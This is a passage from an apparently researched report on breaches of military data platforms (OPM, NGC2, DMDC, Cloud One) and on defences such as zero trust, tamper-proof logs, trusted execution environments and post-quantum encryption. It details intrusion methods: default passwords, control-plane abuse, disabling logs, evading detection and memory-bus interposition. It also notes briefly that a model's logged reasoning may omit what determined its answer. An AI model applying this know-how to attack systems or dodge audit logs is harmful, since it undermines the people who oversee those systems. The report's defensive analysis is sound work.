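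People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations, which is called automation bias. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that this bias replaces a commander's judgement with deference. Reviewers can resist it better if they see the evidence before the score and can reject an entry without explaining the delay. Neither measure would have saved the pharmacist if the reviewer had only one phone company's log, because a false call record looks the same as a real one.

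An army can test its reviewers with entries it knows are false. If they reject 30 out of 50, they would probably miss about 40% of similarly convincing entries from an attacker. INSS recommends exercises that test how people behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. The army should run these exercises on a training copy of the system so that nobody attacks an invented target. Reviewers who know it is an exercise may, however, check more carefully than usual.

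## Breaches of shared military data platforms, 2015 to 2026

A captured HIIDE scanner could expose about 22,000 people. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen files on nearly 22 million people from one agency. Armies and governments have since linked more of their databases so that staff can search them from one place and commanders can see the data on one screen. A single break-in can now expose records that used to be kept in separate systems.

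Hackers are known to have breached platforms that hold personnel, supply and intelligence data, but these platforms are not AI systems. The platform closest to military AI in this period is the US Army's NGC2. Public evidence shows that it had serious weaknesses, but not that it was breached.

### The theft of US personnel files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept personnel files for much of the US government, along with the background investigations used for security clearances. According to GAO's 2018 audit *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, hackers took personnel files on 4.2 million government employees, background information on 21 million people, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of those people. The hackers logged in with a contractor's credentials, installed malware and stayed in the network for at least 14 months.

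A clearance file names a person's relatives, foreign contacts and old addresses, and may mention debts or drug use. That is useful for blackmail. But a foreign intelligence service can also learn something from the names that are missing. OPM held files on State Department employees, while the CIA kept its own. Suppose that an American embassy lists 200 diplomats (all the numbers here are invented) and that 170 of them appear in the stolen files:

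200 − 170 = 30 people to watch

Some of the 30 will be new employees or staff from other agencies. Hotel or airline records could narrow the list further, for instance by showing who was in the same city as a suspected informer on the same three dates. In September 2015, The Washington Post reported that the CIA had pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy because officials feared this kind of comparison. It is not publicly known how often such comparisons have worked.

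The stolen fingerprints could expose anyone who travels under a false name. If border guards scan an officer's fingers and search the stolen set, they could find a match and learn the officer's real name.

### How testers got into weapon systems

GAO's 2018 audit suggests that many Pentagon officials were wrong to think weapons were safer than office networks like OPM's because they had no direct connection to the internet. The audit reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 in which Pentagon teams attacked weapon systems still under development. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could have made a mission fail.

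The testers rarely needed advanced methods. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a test official said such times are a poor measure of security because a determined enemy can spend months on a password. Several systems used commercial software with its default password, which the testers looked up online. One system correctly limited access by user role but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

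Once inside, one team watched the operators' screens live and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

GAO doesn't say how often the testers went unnoticed, but it describes several serious failures. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. One intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. In several other tests, the system's logs recorded the intrusion, but nobody read them.

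The programmes still had time to fix these flaws before troops received the weapons, but they did not always do so. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test. The tests probably missed many flaws, because most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. On another programme, testers were not allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon relied on it.

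GAO also found that weapons sometimes share networks with personnel and logistics systems. An intruder who gets into a badly protected office system may be able to move from there to a weapon system.

Later audits describe uneven progress. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covered 24 of the Pentagon's business programmes, such as those for health care and personnel. Two had no cybersecurity strategy, and four had no plan to adopt zero trust by the 2027 deadline. DOT&E had too little data to judge how well the joint system Cyber Command uses for its operations would withstand a cyberattack.

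In 2018, GAO warned that adding security late costs more than designing it in. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the example of the E-7A, a radar aircraft whose software costs rose partly because the Air Force required more security engineering after the programme had started. The Air Force also bought hardware for the first 30 sets of an F-22 fighter sensor upgrade while the programme was still planning its penetration tests. By contrast, officials from a hypersonic missile programme reported that tests had so far not required design changes.

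### The NGC2 memo

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and some of its applications use AI. It is meant to combine data whose separation used to limit the damage from a break-in. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees Army networks, complained that data was "siloed in all these different places" and called it "the new ammunition", according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

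In 2025, the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said it had one working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. A Reuters report, published as BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, describes what Chiulli found:

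- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance and whether or not they needed it.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment.

Automatic scans often flag harmless code, so the last figure doesn't mean an attacker had 600 ways to break in. Even so, Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system".

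Open access is especially dangerous on a platform with many users. Suppose that 10,000 soldiers have accounts and that each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hijacked during an operation (an invented figure). The chance that an enemy hijacks at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A stolen account exposes whatever its user can open, whether that is 1% of the data or all of it. Because the logs are missing, the Army couldn't tell what the thief had read and would have to assume that the enemy knew every position, target and source on the platform.

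### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing flaws. According to ExecutiveGov, Garciga said the Army had worked with the developer to mitigate the flaws. Palantir said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform".

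Palantir's statement may well be true, but it doesn't address the memo's main criticisms, which concerned software from other companies and access to the data. A system can expose all its data to every user even if one of its components has no flaws.

The Army's reply is more convincing, since prototypes are reviewed to find flaws. But Anduril reported on its website on 30 September that soldiers had used this prototype to fire 26 live howitzer missions at Fort Carson in Colorado. It is not publicly known which flaws the developers had fixed by then.

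### Fixes and tests by August 2026

By summer 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising the Army's command systems, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform. Security teams then keep scanning it while soldiers use it. *Foundation for Modern Mission Command*, published by the supplier Onebrief, supports this account. It says the company submitted several types of scan, which outside reviewers checked before an Army official approved its planning software. Onebrief sells that software, so it has an interest in making the checks sound strict.

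| Problem in the memo | Change reported by August 2026 | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Every user could open all data | The Army said it had mitigated the risks | How narrowly the system now limits each user |
| No log of what users did | Monitoring tools watch how applications behave | Whether logs also cover each user's searches |
| Unchecked software from other companies | Scans and reviews before and after installation | How many known flaws remain |

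During one recent test, the monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for signs of an attack. This is a clear improvement on a platform that couldn't monitor what its users were doing. However, a false alarm in battle could cut soldiers off from an application they need.

An early version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and in moving vehicles. After commanders complained, the suppliers let soldiers log in once and moved other checks into the background. The change probably makes soldiers less likely to write passwords on the tablet, but a tablet that stays logged in is more useful to whoever captures it.

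In May 2026, the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in an exercise that included cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) mentions these attacks but does not give the results. The same statement announced that Anduril, with Palantir and Raft, would supply a common data layer for two divisions that had been testing rival versions. With a common layer, engineers can fix a flaw once for both divisions, but an attacker who finds it first can use it against both.

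About 10,000 soldiers then tested the platform for ten days in the Mojave Desert in July. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup, which would also help if an enemy jammed the network.

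The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "ready, but not done". The Washington Times (2025) had reported in December 2025 that Congress was considering withholding half of the programme's development money until it had proof that the system worked. The Army nevertheless plans to give NGC2 to more units and has asked for about $4 billion for the next year.

### Records of 2.8 million military personnel

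On 16 July 2026, military staff found a problem in a file-sharing system at the Defense Manpower Data Center. The center holds records on more than 60 million people, including troops, veterans, contractors and their families. According to Militarnyi's *Data Leak at the Pentagon Affects Over 3 Million* (2026), outsiders had been able to open unencrypted files since at least October 2025. The files covered 2.76 million living people and about 294,000 dead people, together about 5% of those in the center's records.

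The files contained names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and job specialties, according to Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026). The job specialties may matter most to a foreign army, because an intelligence service can use them to pick out linguists, drone crews and codebreakers from among millions of people. If it also had the OPM files, it could look those people up to find their relatives and debts.

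The center also manages the identities behind the smart cards and passwords that open Pentagon computers, buildings and bases, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Millions of US Military Personnel Records During Months-Long Data Breach* (2026). An intruder who could issue valid cards could gain access without stealing one. There is no public evidence that the intruders reached this part of the center.

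The Pentagon said that only a small number of unauthorised users had opened the files and that it had no sign of misuse, but it didn't explain how it knew. Misuse by a spy would be hard to detect, because a spy has no reason to use the files for financial fraud. The Pentagon offered credit monitoring, which helps protect against identity theft but not against a foreign government's use of the data. No one has publicly identified the intruders.

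Encryption would have helped only if the file-sharing system had no access to the keys, because many such systems decrypt files for anyone they wrongly accept as an authorised user. Deleting files once the recipient had collected them would have been simpler and might have cut the loss considerably. *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) brought news of the warning letters to the public on 24 September, ten weeks after the discovery.

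### What an analyst's searches reveal

In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, found that hackers had entered a system for analysing open sources, such as news, satellite images and commercial data. One source said the exposure was limited and involved no classified information (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). Another said the disruption was over (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).

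Anyone can buy most of the material in such a system, but not the record of how analysts use it. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary who sees what analysts search for learns about American priorities and blind spots "without ever touching a classified file". For example, if analysts suddenly requested 40 satellite images of one remote valley, a government with a secret missile site there would know it had been found, and a government with a site in the next valley would know it had not. It is not publicly known whether these hackers saw any searches.

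Bernstein added that such systems are hard to protect because they must stay connected to the open internet. An agency can reduce the risk by deleting old search histories, although investigators may need them later to catch a disloyal analyst.

### Cloud One and its control plane

Three days later, Reuters reported a breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Cloud One uses services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google, and runs scores of applications. Some handle pay and personnel data. One combines air defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites around the world, according to *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

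One of Reuters' sources said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators manage everything on the platform. The source compared it to a universal remote. A hacker who breaks into a single application usually gets only that application's data. Someone with full rights on the control plane could do much more:

- create new administrator accounts, which may survive after engineers fix the original flaw
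- copy the storage under a database without ever logging in to the database
- change which networks and people can reach an application
- switch off logs, or delete the applications themselves.

Encrypting stored data offers limited protection if the keys are in the same cloud, because an administrator there can often grant themselves permission to use them. Keys held elsewhere are safer but, like the scanners, need a working connection.

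"Reaching" the control plane can also mean much less than this, because some cloud accounts can only view settings. A hacker with such an account would learn which applications exist and how they connect, which is useful for planning an attack but doesn't reveal anyone's records. Reuters' source said intruders could in theory check the status of aircraft or track spare parts, and it was unclear whether these hackers had. Rees (2026), a security trainer, also stresses in the explainer *Air Force Cloud One Breach* that nobody has said how far they got.

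### Two accounts of the breach

The day after Reuters' report, the Associated Press quoted an unnamed person who called the breach a minor nuisance. The table compares Reuters' account with the AP's, which ABC News published as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026).

| | Reuters | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Five unnamed people | One unnamed person |
| Date | Discovered in about the past month | Hackers got in early in 2026 |
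| Seriousness | "A big deal", in one source's words | A minor nuisance |
| Systems | Control plane, according to one source | No mission-critical or classified systems affected |
| Consequences | Updates blocked, migrations paused, some administrators' rights revoked | Threat mitigated, investigation continuing |
| Stolen data | Not established | Not mentioned |

Both dates could be right. If so, the hackers may have had access for most of the year before anyone noticed. That would be long enough to do serious damage, although it doesn't show that they did any.

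The AP's source may also be right that no classified system was affected, but an enemy could still use unclassified records of personnel, munitions and spare parts to work out which squadrons are ready to fight. The disruption Reuters describes is better evidence of how worried the Air Force was than of what the hackers achieved, since careful engineers would revoke rights and stop changes until they knew more. The severity of the breach remains uncertain because the claim about the control plane and the description "minor nuisance" each rest on one anonymous source. Neither account reports that anyone took targeting data.

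The Air Force declined to discuss the breach. In 2023, Cloud One's managers had claimed a "100% success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempted intrusions, but such a rate can include only detected attempts.

### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

AI models can search software for flaws much faster than people can. Reuters describes this as a particular problem for cloud networks, which contain a lot of software and where one flaw may give access to many applications. Neither Reuters nor the AP reports that the Cloud One hackers used AI.

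Faster discovery affects defenders even when they know about a flaw. Once a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can study it to work out what was wrong, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. GAO's 2018 audit describes a weapon programme that was supposed to install repairs within 21 days but sometimes needed months to test them. Suppose that attackers used to need ten days to exploit a published flaw and that AI cuts this to one (both numbers are invented):

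| Time to install the repair | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 21 − 10 = 11 | 21 − 1 = 20 |
| 90 days | 90 − 10 = 80 | 90 − 1 = 89 |

Exposure nearly doubles for the programme that meets its deadline but grows by only about a tenth for the slow one, which was already exposed most of the time. A 21-day deadline would no longer give reasonable protection. To get back to 11 days of exposure, the first programme would have to install repairs in 12 days.

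Hurried repairs can cause new failures. In November 2026, American officials said that repairs to flaws that AI had found were a likely cause of a fault in the aviation authority's network that grounded aircraft across the country. A bad repair to a targeting system could send a missile to the wrong place, which is why weapon programmes test for so long.

After discovering the Cloud One breach, the Air Force blocked updates to applications on the platform, so staff couldn't install fixes just as the technology industry disclosed a new batch of serious flaws. The block may have been necessary to study the intrusion, but it left known flaws open to other attackers.

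Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before an enemy does. They have an advantage because they can search the full source code before release. This advantage is much smaller for old systems whose code belongs to a contractor or that can be repaired only when a ship returns to port.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive the department's rules on testing, contracts and hiring. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for deployment within a month. They criticise the policy but agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed.

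The case for speed is strong where the old process is slowest. GAO's 2026 assessment found that the Pentagon's major weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and GAO worries about adversaries who adopt new technology faster. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If a language model is updated every three months, the certified version will be four to six versions old when it passes and may lack later fixes.

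Army officers add that testing in the field finds problems that paperwork misses. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, told reporters in the desert that failures there were "good" because the Army could then drop whatever didn't work. Ellis argued that building NGC2 first and taking it apart for security checks afterwards would "take forever". DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also favours early testing, when cyber flaws are cheaper and easier to fix. This is a good argument for checking software continuously, but it does less to justify giving 10,000 people access before anyone has checked it.

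### The reply

Kane and Chaudhry reply that the Pentagon has removed checks faster than it has built replacements. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of AI. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, by about half. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The June memorandum said that AI should be reliable and controllable, but it named no office to ensure this and provided no money. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for all three.

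Kane and Chaudhry's best example is Maven, which identified objects correctly 60% of the time in tests by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may be much better now, but nobody outside the programme can tell, even though the United States used it to help choose thousands of targets in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that skipping tests may not ultimately save time, because soldiers stop using a system they have learned to distrust.

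They would speed up security checks by having the Pentagon give fast-changing models provisional approval and then monitor them continuously, which they consider safer than certifying a version that is soon out of date. They would keep the separate test of whether a model is accurate enough for its job before anyone uses it to choose targets.

Provisional approval is a sensible compromise, but it depends on working monitoring. When an Army official reviewed NGC2 in September 2025, the system kept no record of what its users were doing, so nobody could have noticed an intruder if it had been provisionally approved. The Pentagon could require working logs and access limits for provisional approval, and engineers can check for both in much less than 30 days.

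## Security measures as they stand in December 2026

Engineers designing a military identity system should assume that the enemy will capture some of its scanners and break into part of its network, so the design has to limit how much data each capture or breach exposes and for how long. Most measures protect the databases and devices that feed military AI rather than the models themselves. It is not publicly known how many of these measures any army has combined in one system.

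### Small local copies

Suppose that an army has 400 scanners and a central database of one million people. It loses eight scanners a year, and the enemy takes one in ten of these while it is unlocked. (All the numbers are invented.) Assume also that encryption protects the locked ones. If every scanner holds the whole database, a single unlocked scanner exposes everyone, and the chance of this within a year is:

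1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

Over five years, with 40 scanners lost, it rises to 98.5%. If each scanner holds only 3,000 records, the expected loss per year is at most:

8 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 2,400 records

The real figure would be lower if patrols carry overlapping lists, because some of the lost records would be the same.

| | All 1,000,000 records on each scanner | 3,000 records on each scanner |
|---|---|---|
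| Chance of losing an unlocked scanner in a year | 57% | 57% |
| Records exposed by the first such loss | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected records exposed in a year | About 570,000 | At most 2,400 |

Small copies reduce the harm from a captured scanner, even if its encryption fails, but they don't make capture less likely. An enemy who could read all eight lost scanners would get at most 24,000 records a year from small copies, compared with the whole database from large ones.

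A patrol won't recognise a wanted man from a province its list doesn't cover. If the patrol has a signal, it can send his face template to the central database. A template of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, which a very slow radio (2,400 bits a second) can send in about seven seconds. A patrol without a signal has to let him go or hold him until it gets an answer.

A shorter list also gives soldiers fewer false matches. If they scan 1,000 people a day at a false match rate of one in a million, they get about three false matches a day instead of 1,000.

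Each record can also hold less information. The scanners in Afghanistan stored which agency employed someone, but a guard at a gate only needs to know whether to admit them.

### Keys that expire

Someone who captures a locked scanner can work on it for months, but expiring keys reduce the time available. When a patrol leaves its base, the server gives each scanner a key that decrypts its list. The scanner's security chip erases the key after a set period, such as 72 hours, unless the server renews it. The chip needs its own clock because that person could set the scanner's clock back. It should also keep the key in memory that goes blank when the battery dies. The Chaos Computer Club read the data on a scanner ten years after its last patrol, which would have been impossible if the data had been encrypted with a key of this kind.

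The scanner's login to the central database should expire as well. The army can cancel the login of a scanner that soldiers report missing, but expiry also cuts off a scanner whose loss nobody has noticed.

Key expiry does little to protect a scanner that is captured unlocked, because the captor can copy the records within minutes. A patrol out of contact for five days would also lose its watchlist for the last two. Some patrols in Afghanistan went weeks without a connection and would have needed longer-lasting keys, although remote patrols may also be the most likely to lose a scanner.

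The scanner can encrypt each new enrolment with a public key and keep no readable copy, so that only a private key at the base can decrypt it. Anyone who captures the scanner unlocked then can't read the previous day's enrolments, but the soldiers can't either, so they can't correct a mistake or use the scanner to recognise someone they enrolled the day before.

### Access decided record by record

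In a central database, engineers can limit what an intruder gets by having the system decide separately, for each record, whether a user may open it. The system compares facts about the user with labels on the record. A rule might be:

allow = (clearance ≥ label) and (district is in the user's area) and (user has a current task involving this person)

If any part is false, the record stays closed. A guard could see the instruction "detain" but not the informer's report behind it.

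*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so a summary of secret records should also be labelled secret. Search software should also remove any records the user is not allowed to open before passing results to a language model, because users can often get a model to repeat text it has been given.

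A daily limit helps against someone who steals an account. The hackers who broke into the Office of Personnel Management took background information on 21 million people. With one account limited to 200 records a day, this would have taken:

21,000,000 ÷ 200 = 105,000 days, or about 288 years

A careful thief would pick the 200 most valuable records each day, and an intruder who copies the storage underneath the database avoids the daily limit.

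The main drawback is the work of labelling. A million records at one minute each would take one analyst more than eight years. Software is faster but makes mistakes, and a label that is too strict may hide a warning from a soldier who needs it. An emergency override can open the record anyway, provided that the system logs the override and alerts a supervisor.

### Zero trust

Access rules only work if the system can verify who is making a request. In a zero trust design, the system checks every request. It confirms the user's identity, for example with a card and a PIN, and checks that the tablet has current software and that nobody has reported it missing. It then applies the access rule and, if the rule allows it, grants access to that record for a few minutes.

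Zero trust makes it harder for an intruder to move from a hacked office computer to a weapon or a target list, because being on the same network gives them no access rights. It protects less well against someone using a stolen account on an approved tablet, and it can fail completely if the software that checks users and devices has a flaw.

Checking each access request means soldiers have to log in more often and depend more on a network connection. If the connection fails, a tablet has to either deny every request or rely on saved permissions. Saved permissions let soldiers keep working, but anyone who captures the tablet can use them too.

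The Pentagon has set itself a 2027 deadline for zero trust. In November 2026, DISA, the agency that runs its networks, was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity and access system for the whole department. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, quotes the agency calling such a system "the critical first layer" of its zero trust design. The Pentagon already checks identities with smart cards, but a system that was not yet a prototype in November is unlikely to be in use across the department by the end of 2027.

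DISA's head, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, said that the department could not move fast enough without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). After the Cloud One breach, experts described zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state (Bernstein, 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*). That description is fair, but the lack of a fixed end state also makes it easier to declare the deadline met.

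### Logs that intruders can't alter

A log of who opened which record helps investigators catch spies and helps the army work out whom to warn after a theft. Skilled intruders therefore try to delete their traces, and someone with full rights on a cloud's control plane can switch the log off.

The NSA recommends recording changes to data in a signed ledger that lets users add entries but not change or delete them. Linking each entry to the one before reveals later deletions. The system should also send each entry immediately to storage run by different administrators, so that an intruder who controls the main platform can't reach the copy. The intruder could still stop new entries, but their sudden absence would be a warning.

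Someone also has to read the log. If 100,000 people, roughly the number who use Maven, each opened 200 records a day, the log would grow by 20 million entries daily. Software that wrongly flagged one entry in 100,000 would raise 200 false alarms a day. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours a day, the full-time work of more than six analysts.

For decision support systems, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep the model's written reasoning, so that auditors can see how it arrived at a target. This would help them reconstruct a bad strike, although the reasoning can leave out what determined the model's answer.

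A permanent log can conflict with deleting personal data. The NSA accepts that operators may need to remove old material from the ledger it recommends. One solution is to log only a random number for each person and to encrypt each person's record with a separate key. Erasing that key makes the record unreadable, including in backups, without altering the log.

### Separate networks

Armies have long kept their most sensitive data on closed networks. A one-way link lets such a network receive reports without sending anything back. The link has a transmitter on the open side and only a receiver on the closed side. Malware that arrives with a report can't send a target list out through that link, but it can still damage or alter the list.

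A one-way link also can't confirm that a message has arrived, so the sender may have to send everything again. Moving data the other way often means carrying it by hand, and portable drives brought malware into the drone computers at Creech. This delays soldiers, which matters most when a target is moving.

Engineers can also split the data itself. One database might hold biometric templates, another names and addresses, and another the reasons for each entry. Each would have different administrators, and a random number would link a person's records across them. An intruder who took over the first database would get faces and irises without names. But commanders buy platforms such as NGC2 to bring data together. Engineers can compromise by letting an application combine the records of one person at a time and blocking bulk exports.

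Separation is especially useful for old equipment that engineers can no longer repair. Bernstein (2026) reports in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defence leaders were working to secure such hardware in December 2026.

### Checking the software supply

Software from a supplier arrives with the army's approval, so malicious code inside it can bypass many of the other defences. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public library of Python software. The package had the same name as a component of a test version of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models. The standard installer gave priority to the public library, so it fetched the malicious package, which sent the attacker usernames, network addresses and private files.

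An army can prevent this by keeping its own library of approved software and blocking its computers from fetching anything else. The installer should also compare each file's hash with the approved hash.

Updating software is not always enough. Keras, another AI tool, added a safe mode that blocks hidden code in model files. But according to Smith and Ingram, it still loads older, vulnerable code when it opens a file made with an earlier version. An attacker can exploit this by supplying an old-format file, so the army has to reject old formats as well. Smith and Ingram also advise testing models on isolated computers before use.

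The NSA suggests requiring suppliers to certify that they trained their models without any data they knew to be compromised. This gives the army someone to hold responsible, but a supplier that hasn't checked its data for poisoning can truthfully certify this.

These checks make soldiers wait longer for new features and repairs. Installing updates on 4 of the 400 scanners first would reveal an update that breaks the scanners right away, but not one designed to wait a month before doing harm.

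### Processors that keep data encrypted in use

A computer normally has to decrypt data before working with it, and a cloud administrator may then be able to copy the decrypted data from memory. In a trusted execution environment, the processor decrypts data only inside the chip and encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules. This is much faster than homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it is still encrypted.

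Before sending any records, the army needs evidence that the protection is on. In a procedure called remote attestation, the processor signs a report describing its state and the software it is running. The army checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and releases the decryption key only if the report is correct. In principle, an intruder on the control plane who copied the machine's memory would then see only encrypted data.

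Researchers broke this protection on several widely used processors in 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe placing a small device between a server's memory module and its slot to record what passed through. The encryption was deterministic:

encrypted value = E(key, memory address, data)

The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, so repeated values revealed information about the data. The researchers extracted the key used for attestation reports from an Intel processor whose status was fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false reports and pass Nvidia's check for protected AI processors while running the work without protection.

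The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. Sakurai (2026) reports in *TEE Anchor* that another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, made several memory addresses point to the same physical location.

Both attacks require physical access to the server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel takes the same position and has said it cannot update the memory encryption on existing chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 among those affected. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory,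 while the server version supports a terabyte.

Sakurai proposes checking who owns the machine. The owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique number, and the army accepts only processors on its own list. In tests, this added about five milliseconds to each check. The method stops an enemy from passing off a machine in the enemy's laboratory as one of the army's, but assumes the enemy can't get at the army's real machines.

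That is reasonable for a guarded data centre but not for a command truck near the front, where the enemy may capture the server. Encrypted processing is therefore most useful against a cloud provider's staff or a remote hacker.

Physically guarding servers doesn't prevent every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that used only software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. An army that relies on these processors should be able to move its work to another type quickly.

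### Encryption that has to last for decades

The US Army generally keeps a record in the biometric database ABIS for 75 years after its last update. A person scanned at age 20 in 2026 will have the same irises at 80, so encryption chosen in 2026 may have to withstand the computers of 2086.

An enemy doesn't have to wait until then to steal the data. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. They can store what they collect and decrypt it when they find a way. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca is that data is in danger if:

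x + y > z

Encrypted data is safe only if x + y ≤ z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to switch to better encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the present encryption. If an army's iris records must stay secret for 60 years and the switch takes four, the present encryption must last at least 64 years.

Stored records usually depend on two kinds of encryption. The record itself is typically encrypted with a cipher such as AES-256, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The best quantum method known would reduce the number of guesses needed to find that key from about 2^256 to 2^128, which is still far too many to be practical. The NSA considers AES-256 resistant to quantum computers.

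Public-key encryption, which computers use to agree on or send a secret key, is the weaker part. The common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, would fail against a large quantum computer. An enemy who had recorded a scanner's upload could then recover the AES key and decrypt the iris scans. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) explains that post-quantum cryptography consists of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

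### The December 2026 warnings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased AI models had led each company to mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods. They now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

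The statement does not name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume it affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. The statement also does not mention any need for a quantum computer, so z in Mosca's rule could be much smaller than forecasts about quantum computers suggest.

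Records that have stayed in a database under AES-256 are probably safe if nobody sent or stored their keys using a vulnerable method. Engineers can often protect these records by re-encrypting only the keys. For the army with one million records, each with its own 32-byte key, that means re-encrypting only 32 megabytes. Re-encryption does not protect copies an enemy has already made. If those copies include encrypted keys or recorded uploads, the army should plan as if the enemy will eventually read them.

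The replacement standards have also been questioned. In November, Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM (a standard for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (a standard for signatures). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of both over the long run.

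The new attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards, much more than older attacks would need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. But the Review Group expects researchers to improve the attack, which is more worrying for iris records that stay sensitive for decades than for passwords that can be changed.

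The group recommends continuing the switch, using the highest security level possible and designing systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. It also encourages combining methods based on different mathematics. For example, a system can compute its key from two others:

key = H(key from method 1, key from method 2)

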